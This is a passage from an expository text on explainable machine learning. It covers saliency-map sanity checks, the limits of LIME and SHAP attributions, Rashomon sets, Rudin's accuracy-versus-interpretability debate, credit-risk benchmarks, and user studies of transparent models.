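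In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first. In another, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess the labels of new images. If a map reflects what the network learned, either change should alter it a great deal.

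Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals as it traces a prediction back to the pixels, failed the first test because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that uses no training or neural network.

People could still make out the outline of a bird in the integrated gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. But the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original pattern almost as soon as the last layers became random, a change that anyone judging the maps by eye would have missed.

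*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the two tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be useless for a practical task.

Later work both supported and questioned the tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated them and found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, responds to random weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticised the procedure. According to the summary in *Playing the network backward* (2026), the similarity scores can stay misleadingly high because the image's structure and the scale of the network's signals survive the randomisation. A high score may therefore be partly due to the test rather than the method.

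Researchers still use the tests. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of a network that recognises crop diseases, the researchers applied them to 40 apple images. They compared Grad-CAM with SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image. The table gives the correlation between each map and the original, where values near zero mean that the map depends on what the network learned:

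| Layers randomised | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last block of features | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

SmoothGrad was better at locating the diseased spots, but its maps barely changed when the researchers destroyed the part of the network that classifies the disease. A map can evidently highlight the right part of a picture largely because of how the picture looks.

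Whether a method passes the test can also depend on how researchers measure similarity. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, one kind of map scored 0.963 out of 1 for similarity after randomisation, which suggests a clear failure, but the overlap between the most important tenth of the regions fell to 10.9%, about what chance would produce. A method's results on one network may also not carry over to another, since integrated gradients did fairly well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tested it on a weather-forecasting network.

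### Why methods disagree

Methods that work as intended can give different explanations. For the rejected applicant from earlier, the long history counted about four-fifths as much as the debt with one setting of LIME, a fifth as much with another, and half as much in SHAP. All three results describe the same simple rule and none contains an error, but they differ because each measures something slightly different.

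Explanation methods also disagree about images. *qZACH-ViT* applied several methods to one prediction about an eye scan. Some highlighted a narrow region low in the picture, while others spread the importance much more widely.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that the freedom to choose among explanations matters most when an explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests. A lender that wants to avoid appeals can pick whichever defensible explanation is hardest to contest, because there is no single correct explanation that an applicant or an examiner could use to challenge it. Providers can also manipulate explanations to hide which features a model uses.

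An applicant who finds a fault in a LIME or SHAP explanation is disputing only an approximation of the model, as Leonelli (2026) points out in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, so the lender can withdraw the explanation without changing the decision.

Leonelli agrees with Rudin's criticism but thinks her remedy no longer fits large language models, because nobody can replace one with a decision tree. Leonelli's alternative is to have the language model extract the facts of a case and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. The reasoning then happens in the network, which people can read. An applicant could challenge a particular link in the network, but the language model might still misread the application, and Leonelli describes the translation between the model and the network as unsolved.

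### What attributions cannot show

Some of these failures are not due to poor methods. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, that give each feature a share of the prediction, with the shares adding up to the whole. In these methods, a feature's share for the sum of two models is also the sum of its shares for each model. The paper proves that, if the class of possible models is rich enough, such methods can give a feature the same share in models that behave quite differently near the record being explained.

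When a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. Suppose two lenders' models use only income, both give an applicant who earns $50,000 an approval score of 0.6, and both have an average score of 0.5. The SHAP value is 0.1 in each, but one score may rise as income increases from $50,000 while the other falls. The applicant therefore can't learn from the SHAP value whether earning slightly more would help, and a test that relied on that value alone would do no better than guessing.

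Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked when an explanation tells people anything beyond the prediction itself. They start from a class *F* of models that the recipient considers possible. The prediction *f*(*x*) and then the explanation *e* narrow it down:

F_predict = all *g* in *F* with *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*)

F_explain = all *g* in F_predict for which *e* is also a valid explanation at *x*

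The explanation is informative if the models in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of predictions than those in F_predict on some random samples of other records. Otherwise the recipient can't rule out any behaviour on other records.

| Explanation | If the model can be arbitrarily complicated | What would make it informative |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Uninformative | A limit on the gradient and how fast it changes |
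| SHAP values | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree |
| Anchor with 100% precision | Informative | Nothing further |
| Counterfactual from an ordinary search | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree |
| Counterfactual that is provably the closest | Informative | Nothing further |

The proof for SHAP uses a tree of unlimited depth, which can put a tiny region around each of a thousand other applicants and make any decision there. This doesn't change the first applicant's SHAP values, because they depend only on the overall average and on records that share at least one exact value with that applicant. By contrast, a perfect anchor fixes the decision throughout a region. A provably closest counterfactual does too, since everyone nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as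 the applicant. Ordinary counterfactual programs don't guarantee this.

The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so adding more doesn't help. However, the results only cover what people can conclude with certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open what people could conclude with high probability. They also accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs.

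These theorems partly support Rudin, because they confirm that common explanations can't justify firm conclusions about a model that could behave in any way. But a model can meet the conditions without being readable. For example, a decision tree limited to a depth of 20 questions can have more than a million leaves. Perfect anchors also show that a statement about a complicated model can be both true and useful.

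*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If debt and late payments nearly always occur together, retraining can produce two equally accurate models, one that relies more on debt and one that relies more on late payments. A faithful ranking has to put debt first for one model and late payments first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both, and a complete ranking can't leave the two features tied. The proof doesn't assume that the models are black boxes, so it also applies to feature rankings for transparent models.

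### Rebuilding a model from its explanation

If an explanation describes how features affect a model's predictions, people should be able to use it to predict the model's output. Selbæk and Hammer tested this in September 2026 on 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs, with four types of black box. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, added the effects up and compared the result with the black box's predictions on new records. They fitted only the overall level, so the rest of each estimate came from the explanation.

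In the loan example, partial dependence gives each fact an effect of +0.25 when present and −0.25 when absent, around an average of 0.5. Adding these effects to the average gives scores of 1.25 for applicants with three facts, 0.75 for two, 0.25 for one and −0.25 for none. The lender's decisions are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so every score is off by 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the decisions is 0.25, so the rebuilt predictor recovers 75% of the variation.

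On the real datasets, the average share was 80% for SHAP, 71% for accumulated local effects, 70% for partial dependence and 54% for LIME. As a check, Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each feature's curve, and all four methods then did worse than predicting the average. LIME's low score is partly due to scale, since it rose to 76% when they let the program stretch or shrink each curve.

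SHAP's lead depends on correlation between features. Selbæk and Hammer prove that, when features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best possible additive summary of a model. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence in all five synthetic designs with independent features, but it did better on 12 of the 13 real datasets, where features are correlated. A developer therefore needs to know how the features are related to choose the better method.

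They also tested the measures researchers use to judge explanations. They damaged explanations by known amounts, by adding noise or shuffling the values, and recorded how often each measure rated the intact version better. Random ratings would do so 50% of the time.

| Measure | Mild noise | Shuffled values | Average over all damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 94% | 100% | 98% |
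| Rebuilt predictor | 93% | 100% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | 76% | 35% | 74% |
| Sparseness | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | 34% | 28% | 32% |

Sparseness and complexity give better scores to explanations that concentrate on a few features. Noise tends to inflate some feature at random, so the damaged explanation looks more focused and scores better. Infidelity depends mostly on the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. The researchers damaged the curves from which several measures are calculated, so another kind of damage might change the order of the top-ranked measures. But a measure that gives a shuffled explanation a better score than the original can't be measuring faithfulness.

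Selbæk and Hammer say their results lean against Rudin, partly because the black boxes were accurate. Their evidence on faithfulness is weaker than this conclusion suggests. A rebuilt predictor measures fidelity, which is how well an explanation reproduces outputs, and the postcode rule had high fidelity. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons, and that a fidelity score doesn't show whether people can contest a decision.

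### Explanation Cards

If people can't tell where an explanation fails, its provider could be made responsible for finding out. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation that lists the conclusions people can and can't draw from it.

Their first example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in her account. A bank turns her down for a loan and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. If she saves $5,000 a year, she will be 34 when she reapplies. She assumes that the advice will still hold at that age, and that saving more than $14,000 can't hurt her chances. With a complicated model, either assumption could be false.

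To show what a card could look like, the researchers trained a decision tree on German credit data. The card advises a rejected applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It says that any larger amount also works, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It adds that housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or in the number of dependants might alter the decision. An ordinary counterfactual would have given only the initial advice, and an applicant could easily have opened both accounts on the same day.

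A second card is for doctors who use SHAP with a model that predicts heart disease. A plot of SHAP values against age may slope upwards, suggesting that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. But for one patient in the study, the predicted risk fell when the researchers raised only the age, because the SHAP values of the other features changed too. The card therefore shows the largest and smallest changes in prediction that age causes among the 50 most similar patients. If that range is wide, the doctor knows not to read the plot as a description of the predictions.

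The cards address Rudin's complaint that nobody knows where an explanation is wrong. They also turn uninformative explanations into informative ones, because a guaranteed region around a counterfactual works like a perfect anchor. But the applicant has to trust the bank to calculate that region honestly, and the region may be too small to be useful. The loan card is an easy case because a program can read such regions directly from the leaves of a decision tree. Proving similar guarantees for a large neural network takes far more computation. Günther and colleagues leave it to future user studies to test whether people who receive a card draw fewer wrong conclusions.

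## Whether transparent models are less accurate

A lender may distrust every explanation of a black box but still keep it because it seems to predict defaults better than any model people can read. Breiman's 2001 paper "Two Cultures" also took the view that black boxes predict better than readable models. Rudin notes that Breiman gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but only a B for prediction.

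DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart that placed deep learning at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Rudin pointed out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that the chart's axes had no scale, and called it a "myth" that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

### The claim in dispute

Rudin's claim that there is not necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is easy to defend, since a single problem without one proves it. In 2025 Rudin made a stronger claim, that very sparse models perform about as well as complicated black boxes on most tabular problems with noisy outcomes. An outcome is noisy if people with identical records can end up differently. For example, two borrowers may look the same on paper, but one loses a job and defaults.

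This claim doesn't cover photographs or text. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so its label involves no chance. Rudin accepts that enormously complex neural networks dominate such problems, but she writes that they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems, and that they can't.

She also counts more models as simple than Breiman probably did. She includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, including additive models and optimised trees, and thinks Breiman had in mind only linear models and trees from his own program, CART. Unlike a linear model, an additive model can represent a risk of reoffending that falls during a person's twenties and then levels off.

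CART can miss a good small tree. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) report in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that CART rarely finds a nearly optimal tree, even when researchers rerun it on many samples of the same data.

Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already reported results like Rudin's in a comment on Breiman's paper. He found that models with 27 to 36 features did equally well on test data. His large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception.

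### Rashomon sets

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes. Rudin thinks this effect undermines Breiman's view of accuracy, because a large collection of good models is likely to include a simple one.

The Rashomon set contains every model in a class *F* whose error *L* is within a margin θ of the lowest error in that class:

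R(*F*, θ) = all *f* in *F* with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(best model in *F*) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set.

In the loan example, there are 256 ways to assign "repay" or "default" to the eight combinations of facts. Suppose borrowers default exactly as the lender's rule predicts, and the margin is 10 percentage points. Any other model gets at least one of the eight combinations wrong, an error of at least 12.5%, so the Rashomon set contains only the rule. Now suppose chance reverses 30% of the outcomes. A model that was right about a share *a* of the original outcomes is right about 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *a*) of the new ones.

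| | No noise | 30% of outcomes reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the lender's rule | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy of "default if high debt" | 75% | 60% |
| Models in the Rashomon set | 1 of 256 | 37 of 256 |

Noise makes every good model worse, and the best one worsens most. The rule's lead over the one-question model shrinks from 25 points to 10, which brings the one-question model into the set.

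### From many good models to a simple one

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, set out conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Rudin and colleagues later summarised the argument in roughly these steps:

1. Take a class of complex models and a class of simple models inside it, such as deep trees and shallow trees.
2. Assume that every complex model has a simple model within some distance δ of it, where models are close if they make similar predictions.
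3. If the Rashomon set is large, it contains a ball of radius δ, meaning a complex model together with everything within that distance.
4. The simple model near the centre of the ball is then in the Rashomon set too, so it is nearly as accurate as the best complex model.
5. If the set has room for several balls whose centres are at least 2δ apart, it contains at least that many simple models.

The argument also requires a smooth loss, so that a small change in a model's predictions causes only a small change in its measured error. The second step is the most likely to fail. Shallow trees can approximate many deep trees, but no small tree closely approximates the 21-fact lending rule from earlier.

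The 2019 paper also gives an example with 100,000 complex models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best on the whole population. If the simple class were a random sample of 526 of the 100,000, it would almost certainly include a good one. Semenova and colleagues call this example artificial, since nobody chooses simple models at random.

If the simple class does contain such a model, then with probability at least 1 − ε its lowest training error satisfies:

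lowest simple error ≤ best complex error + γ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*n*)

γ is the margin for a good model, *n* is the number of training records, and the best complex error is measured over the whole population. With 10,000 records and ε = 0.01, the last term is about 1.5 percentage points. If γ is one point, the simple model can be up to 2.5 points worse under the formula.

So the theorem can't exclude an accuracy gap of one or two points, which is often the size in dispute. Nobody can check its main assumption either, because that would require knowing the models' errors on the whole population. The theory makes accurate simple models plausible, but only experiments can show how accurate they are on a particular problem.

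### Why noise favours simpler models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in four steps why noisy data so often have large Rashomon sets.

First, noise makes a model's errors more variable. The variance of a yes/no error is *L*(1 − *L*), which grows as the error rate *L* approaches 50%. If a model is wrong about 10% of cases and random noise then flips 20% of the labels, its error rate rises to 26% and the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Second, a model's error on the training data predicts its error on new cases less reliably.

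Third, developers notice the difference when they test on held-out data and choose a simpler class of models. When the researchers simulated this step by adding noise to four real datasets, the tree depth that did best on held-out data fell. Fourth, good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. Across 19 datasets, this share, called the Rashomon ratio, was higher for shallow trees than for deep ones, and for linear models with few features than for those with more.

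The researchers prove the first step for several kinds of noise. They prove the fourth only for full trees with yes/no features, assuming that every leaf of every good tree is right clearly more often than wrong, and that some of the features are too weak to produce a good tree by themselves. They acknowledge that most of the support for the link between noise and large Rashomon sets comes from experiments rather than theorems.

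The ratio in the fourth step is also easy to misread because it compares each model with the best one in its own class. In the loan example without noise, eight of the 256 models use at most one fact. Three of those eight tie for best, so the ratio is 37.5%, compared with 0.4% for the full class. But each of those three misclassifies a quarter of borrowers. The held-out tests in the third step, not the ratio, provide the evidence that a simpler class is accurate enough.

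The second step also depends on the amount of data. With more records, training error becomes a better guide to error on new data, so developers can use a more complex model even if the outcomes are just as noisy.

### Listing every good tree

A program called TreeFARMS can list all the sparse decision trees in a Rashomon set. For ProPublica's data on people scored by COMPAS, one such list contains 1,365 trees. Users can browse it for a tree that fits their knowledge of the subject, or filter it for trees that meet a fairness requirement.

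To test the effect of noise, Semenova and colleagues reversed up to a quarter of the labels at random in each of 12 datasets and listed the good trees again with TreeFARMS. On average, the number of good trees rose with the noise. This is better evidence than a comparison between naturally noisy and clean datasets, because only the noise changed. But part of the increase is arithmetic, as in the loan example, because noise brings the models' errors closer together while the margin stays the same.

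These lists show that many small trees are about as good as the best small tree. Researchers still have to compare the best small tree with a black box to see whether the tree is as accurate.

Rudin and colleagues note that the Rashomon set can be tiny if the labels come from a complicated function without noise. A surrogate is trained on labels of this kind, because they are the black box's own outputs. A small tree can therefore imitate a black box badly and still predict the real outcomes as well as the black box does.

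### COMPAS, FICO and the power grid

In Rudin's best-known comparison, a short rule list found by CORELS is about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward County data. This shows that a court doesn't need a secret 137-item questionnaire to get that level of accuracy. But it is weak evidence that simple models can match complex ones, because COMPAS itself may be little more than a logistic regression. The comparison may also favor CORELS, which learned from Broward County's own records, while the weights in COMPAS come from Northpointe's study data.

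Rudin and colleagues cite three studies of recidivism to support their view that boosted trees, random forests and neural networks have no advantage over sparse additive models or simple scoring systems.

The FICO challenge is a more direct test. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on loan applicants for a competition to explain black boxes. According to Rudin and colleagues, the organisers thought that no model could be both accurate and interpretable on these data.

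The usual measure in credit scoring is AUC, the area under a curve that plots the share of defaulters a model catches against the share of good borrowers it wrongly flags. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Suppose two defaulters score 0.8 and 0.4, and two borrowers who repaid score 0.5 and 0.1. The defaulter scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below, a "point" of AUC means 0.01.

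| Model on the FICO data | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
| Support vector machine (curved boundary) | 72.7% | 0.799 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Random forest | 69.7% | 0.757 |

The two-layer model combines related features, such as those about late payments, into subscores, then combines those. Its lead is not evidence that it is better, because most of these results vary by two or three points of AUC between test samples. But the black boxes show no advantage either. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. These results are good evidence for Rudin's claim on one dataset.

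Rudin's third example is a project, begun in 2007, to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York. The data included dispatchers' typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods predicted no better than logistic regression, but power engineers could read the simpler models and point out mistakes in the data. Rudin says in an interview that accuracy then "got much better than the black boxes ever hoped to get" (Scallan, 2026, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*).

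Rudin gives no figures for this improvement. It is also unclear how well a black box would have done after the engineers corrected the data. The readable model may have been most useful for finding the errors, in which case the team could have used it for that and then trained a black box on the corrected data.

### New models for credit risk

The strongest evidence against Rudin's claim comes from newer models for predicting loan defaults, a noisy problem she often discusses. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 classifiers on 14 loan-default datasets of 1,000 to 532,428 borrowers each. TabPFN-3, a newer version of the pretrained transformer described earlier, had the highest average AUC.

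It beat CatBoost on 13 of the 14 datasets and logistic regression on all of them. CatBoost builds an ensemble of trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and was the best of the conventional methods. The researchers also cut nine of the larger datasets down to fewer borrowers. In a separate test, they removed defaulters from six of those nine to make defaults rarer:

| Average AUC | TabPFN-3 | CatBoost | Logistic regression |
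|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 0.764 | 0.750 | 0.715 |
| Nine datasets, cut to 750 borrowers | 0.700 | 0.677 | 0.673 |
| Six of those nine, 15% of borrowers default | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.716 |
| Same six, 0.25% of borrowers default | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.689 |

On the full datasets, logistic regression is 5 points behind TabPFN-3 and 3.5 behind CatBoost. But on the FICO data it was slightly ahead of boosted trees, so the FICO data may not be typical of credit data.

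The gap is wider for another noisy outcome, the share of a loan that the lender loses after a default. On seven datasets, TabPFN-3 explained 54% of the variation in these losses, CatBoost 49% and linear regression 34%.

With only 750 borrowers, CatBoost is barely ahead of logistic regression, as the noise theory would predict. TabPFN-3 is still 2.7 points ahead, probably because its developers trained it in advance on many artificial tables, so it doesn't have to learn everything from those 750 borrowers. The noise theory describes developers who choose a model using one dataset, so it doesn't rule out a pretrained model doing better.

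Such models may not need all their layers to keep this lead. In Cannistraci and Vogt's experiments, described earlier, another pretrained model, TabFM, still outperformed well-tuned boosted trees with half its layers replaced. When they left only one layer in each model, the average loss across six of the models was largest on a dataset whose labels follow a logical rule. This single case fits Rudin's view that complexity matters most when the outcome isn't noisy.

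### The missing additive models

The benchmark's 33 classifiers include no additive model, scoring system, rule list or single decision tree, so it doesn't settle the dispute. Logistic regression is closest to what Rudin recommends, but she regards linear models as too simple for many problems. The results are strong evidence against using plain logistic regression when accuracy matters most, but much weaker evidence against transparent models in general.

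Selbæk and Hammer report average AUCs of 0.917 for their four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear model. Replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves therefore closed half of the gap between it and the black boxes.

However, these figures cover only eight datasets. Three are medical, on breast cancer, diabetes and heart disease. The others are about speech sounds, whether chemicals biodegrade, spam, and the quality of red and white wine. None is about lending or criminal justice. The researchers left out a German credit dataset because most of its columns had only two values, making it unsuitable for comparing curves.

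Some of these labels, such as whether an email is spam, probably involve little chance, so Rudin's claim doesn't cover them. The average doesn't show how the additive model did on the noisier medical datasets. The additive model also had no terms for pairs of features, and adding them could have narrowed the gap further.

If curves also closed half the gap in the credit benchmark, an additive model would be about 2.5 points behind TabPFN-3 and one point behind CatBoost. This is only a guess, but running a modern additive model and an optimised tree on the same 14 datasets would be a simple way to find out.

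### What a small gap costs

A difference of one percentage point in accuracy means 10,000 more wrong decisions for every million applicants. AUC is harder to translate into decisions, because it measures ranking and a lender still has to choose a cut-off. Baesens and colleagues also report results at a cut-off chosen separately for each model. If we combine their average figures, each group of 1,000 defaulters comes with roughly these results:

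| Model | Defaulters caught | Good borrowers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 675 | 790 |
| CatBoost | 655 | 830 |
| Logistic regression | 650 | 1,070 |

These numbers are approximate because they combine averages from very different datasets, but they show that a less accurate model can harm applicants as well as the lender. Logistic regression flags about 280 more people who would have repaid than TabPFN-3 does, and it catches slightly fewer defaulters. Those people can see why the lender turned them down if the model is readable, but the lender might have approved their loans if it had used a more accurate one.

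The difference between the two black boxes, TabPFN-3 and CatBoost, is much smaller. Baesens and colleagues treat models as practically equivalent if their AUCs differ by less than one point. They put the probability that TabPFN-3 wins by more than that at 57% against CatBoost and 87% against logistic regression. An additive model within a point of CatBoost would lose very little accuracy.

AUC also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. Halving every borrower's estimated risk would leave the ranking and the AUC the same. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was off by less than 0.1 points on average. A lender who used TabPFN-3 to decide how much money to set aside for losses would have to correct its probabilities first, which standard methods can do.

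A benchmark gives every model the same finished data, so it can't measure the benefit Rudin describes in the power-grid project, where a readable model helped people improve the data. This benefit could easily be worth more than a point or two of accuracy when records are as messy as New York's, and much less in a bank that has checked the same fields for decades. So far, the evidence for it is mostly individual cases, such as the power-grid project and the pneumonia model.

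### Arbitrary decisions about individuals

A large Rashomon set makes it easier to find a simple model, but it also means that a person's outcome can depend on which model is chosen. In the noisy loan example, "default if high debt" and "default if late payment" are both 60% accurate, but they give different predictions for half of all applicants. Someone with high debt and no late payment is rejected under the first model and approved under the second.

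Semenova and colleagues derive an upper limit on how much the models in a Rashomon set can disagree on average. If the best model's error is *L* and the margin is θ, two of the set's different patterns of predictions, chosen at random, disagree on at most this share of people:

2(*L* + θ)(1 − *L* − θ) + 2θ

With a margin of one percentage point, the limit on disagreement is 13% when the best model is wrong in 5% of cases, and 45% when it is wrong in 30%. Actual disagreement may be much lower, but it can be higher on noisy problems. The conditions that favour Rudin's argument about accuracy therefore also make this problem worse.

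The reasons for a decision can also depend on which model is used. On the FICO data, scrambling the figures for the share of their credit limit that people were using raised the error of logistic regression by 23%, but had no measurable effect on the error of the two-layer additive model. Paying down a credit card might therefore improve an applicant's score with one lender but barely change it with another whose model is equally accurate.

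Keeping a black box doesn't avoid the problem, because the black box is also one of many good models. Rudin and colleagues cite research on medical imaging and other tasks in which changing only the random numbers used in training could greatly change how the model behaved. With a complete list of good trees, a court could at least see how much depends on the choice. If 1,300 of the 1,365 trees predict that a defendant will be rearrested, it hardly matters which one the court uses. If only 700 do, the judge should know that the trees are almost evenly split.

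Rudin and colleagues see an opportunity in having several equally accurate models, since a lender can pick the fairest. But a lender could also pick the one that rejects the least profitable customers. Publishing the chosen model doesn't reveal which alternatives the lender had.

Averaging the predictions of many good models would make individual decisions less arbitrary, but averaging hundreds of readable trees produces an ensemble that nobody can follow. Additive models avoid this problem because a lender can average their curves for each feature to get another additive model, although it may use more features than any of the originals.

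## How people use transparent models and explanations

A lender that gives up a point of accuracy for a readable model expects its staff to benefit from being able to read it. A loan officer who can read the model may be able to predict its decisions, recognise its mistakes, and make better decisions as a result. But one ability doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an officer who knows the rule "deny if at least two of three facts hold" can predict every decision without knowing which denied applicants would have repaid.

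Overruling a model also does harm when the model was right. Suppose a model is right about 85 of 100 loan applicants and a loan officer reverses ten of its decisions. If the model was wrong in six of those ten, the number of correct decisions rises to 87. If it was wrong in only four, the number falls to 83, and the lender would have done better using the model alone.

### Outside facts and typing errors

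Rudin argues that people often know things that aren't in the database, and that a black box makes it hard to combine this knowledge with its output. COMPAS scores, for example, ignore the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to weigh it themselves. Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. A judge who assumes the score already covers the seriousness of the offence may fail to consider it. Another who raises the risk estimate because of past violence may count that violence twice, because the score may already include it. If the formula were public, judges could see what it includes and how much each item counts.

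*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* describes experiments in which people predicted demand for products with an algorithm's help. They tended to take the same weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's every time, whether or not they had useful information that the algorithm lacked. This habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100, and a shopkeeper who always splits the difference predicts 140 and settles on 120. That is too low if the shopkeeper's extra 40 comes from a festival missing from the algorithm's data, and too high if it is only a hunch.

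In a second experiment, showing people which features a black-box algorithm used reduced their error by 25%. This supports Rudin's premise but suggests a less demanding remedy, since a court could publish a list of inputs and keep the weights secret. But a judge could not tell from the list how far to adjust the score.

Rudin's other practical argument concerns typing errors. If a form has 130 entries and staff get 1% of them wrong, independently of each other, the share of forms with at least one mistake is:

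1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 73%

The short rule list from CORELS needs only age, sex and number of prior offences, so if 1% of entries were wrong, about 3% of its forms would contain a mistake. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS have sometimes determined bail decisions, so two people with identical histories can get different outcomes by chance.

The 73% figure overstates the problem for any single score. COMPAS's violence score depends on at most 26 questionnaire items, and 23% of forms would have a mistake in at least one of them. Many of those mistakes would not change the decision. The argument is also an objection to long forms rather than to black boxes, because a readable model with 130 inputs would have just as many input errors. But a defendant who could read the formula would know which entries to check.

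### Pricing apartments with a clear model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran the largest experiments on transparency, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They recruited 3,800 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and asked them to estimate apartment prices with the help of a linear model. Some participants saw a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half saw the model's weights (the "clear" versions) and half saw only its predictions (the "black-box" versions). All four versions gave the same predictions for every apartment but one, so differences in behaviour came from the presentation.

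In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten New York apartments and then assessed twelve new ones. For each new apartment, four groups guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. A fifth group estimated the prices without a model.

People with the clear two-feature model were best at guessing their model's predictions, but they followed them no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments, people with a model did better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying the model's answer.

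The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms got $1.05 million for its bathrooms alone and a price that was far too high. People who could see the $350,000 weight corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. Three more experiments tried to find out why:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did clear models make people worse at correcting the three-bathroom price? |
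|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half got a warning about the unusual layout | Yes without the warning, no difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people focused on the weights overlooked the odd layout. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people's guesses of the model's prediction were still on the screen when they estimated the price. Those with the clear two-feature model guessed best, so they may have anchored on a price that was too high. But anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment left out the guessing and people still did worse with the clear model when they had no warning.

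The third experiment also measured weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's. Someone who starts at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model moved people no more than the eight-feature black box did. Labelling the black box a "human expert" made no difference either.

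These results count against the idea that users will notice a model's mistakes once they can see inside it. They don't favour black boxes in general, because the harm disappeared with a one-line warning. The model's size also mattered. In the first two experiments, people with the clear eight-feature model were the worst at guessing its predictions and at estimating prices. A model with only eight weights, which Rudin would call simple, can therefore already be too much for somebody who has to use it quickly.

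### Transparent models against explained black boxes

The black boxes in the apartment experiments came without explanations. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) compared transparent models with black boxes, both with and without explanations. They recruited 168 people who worked in schools and 168 who worked in real estate. One set of models predicted which students would fail, and the other predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000.

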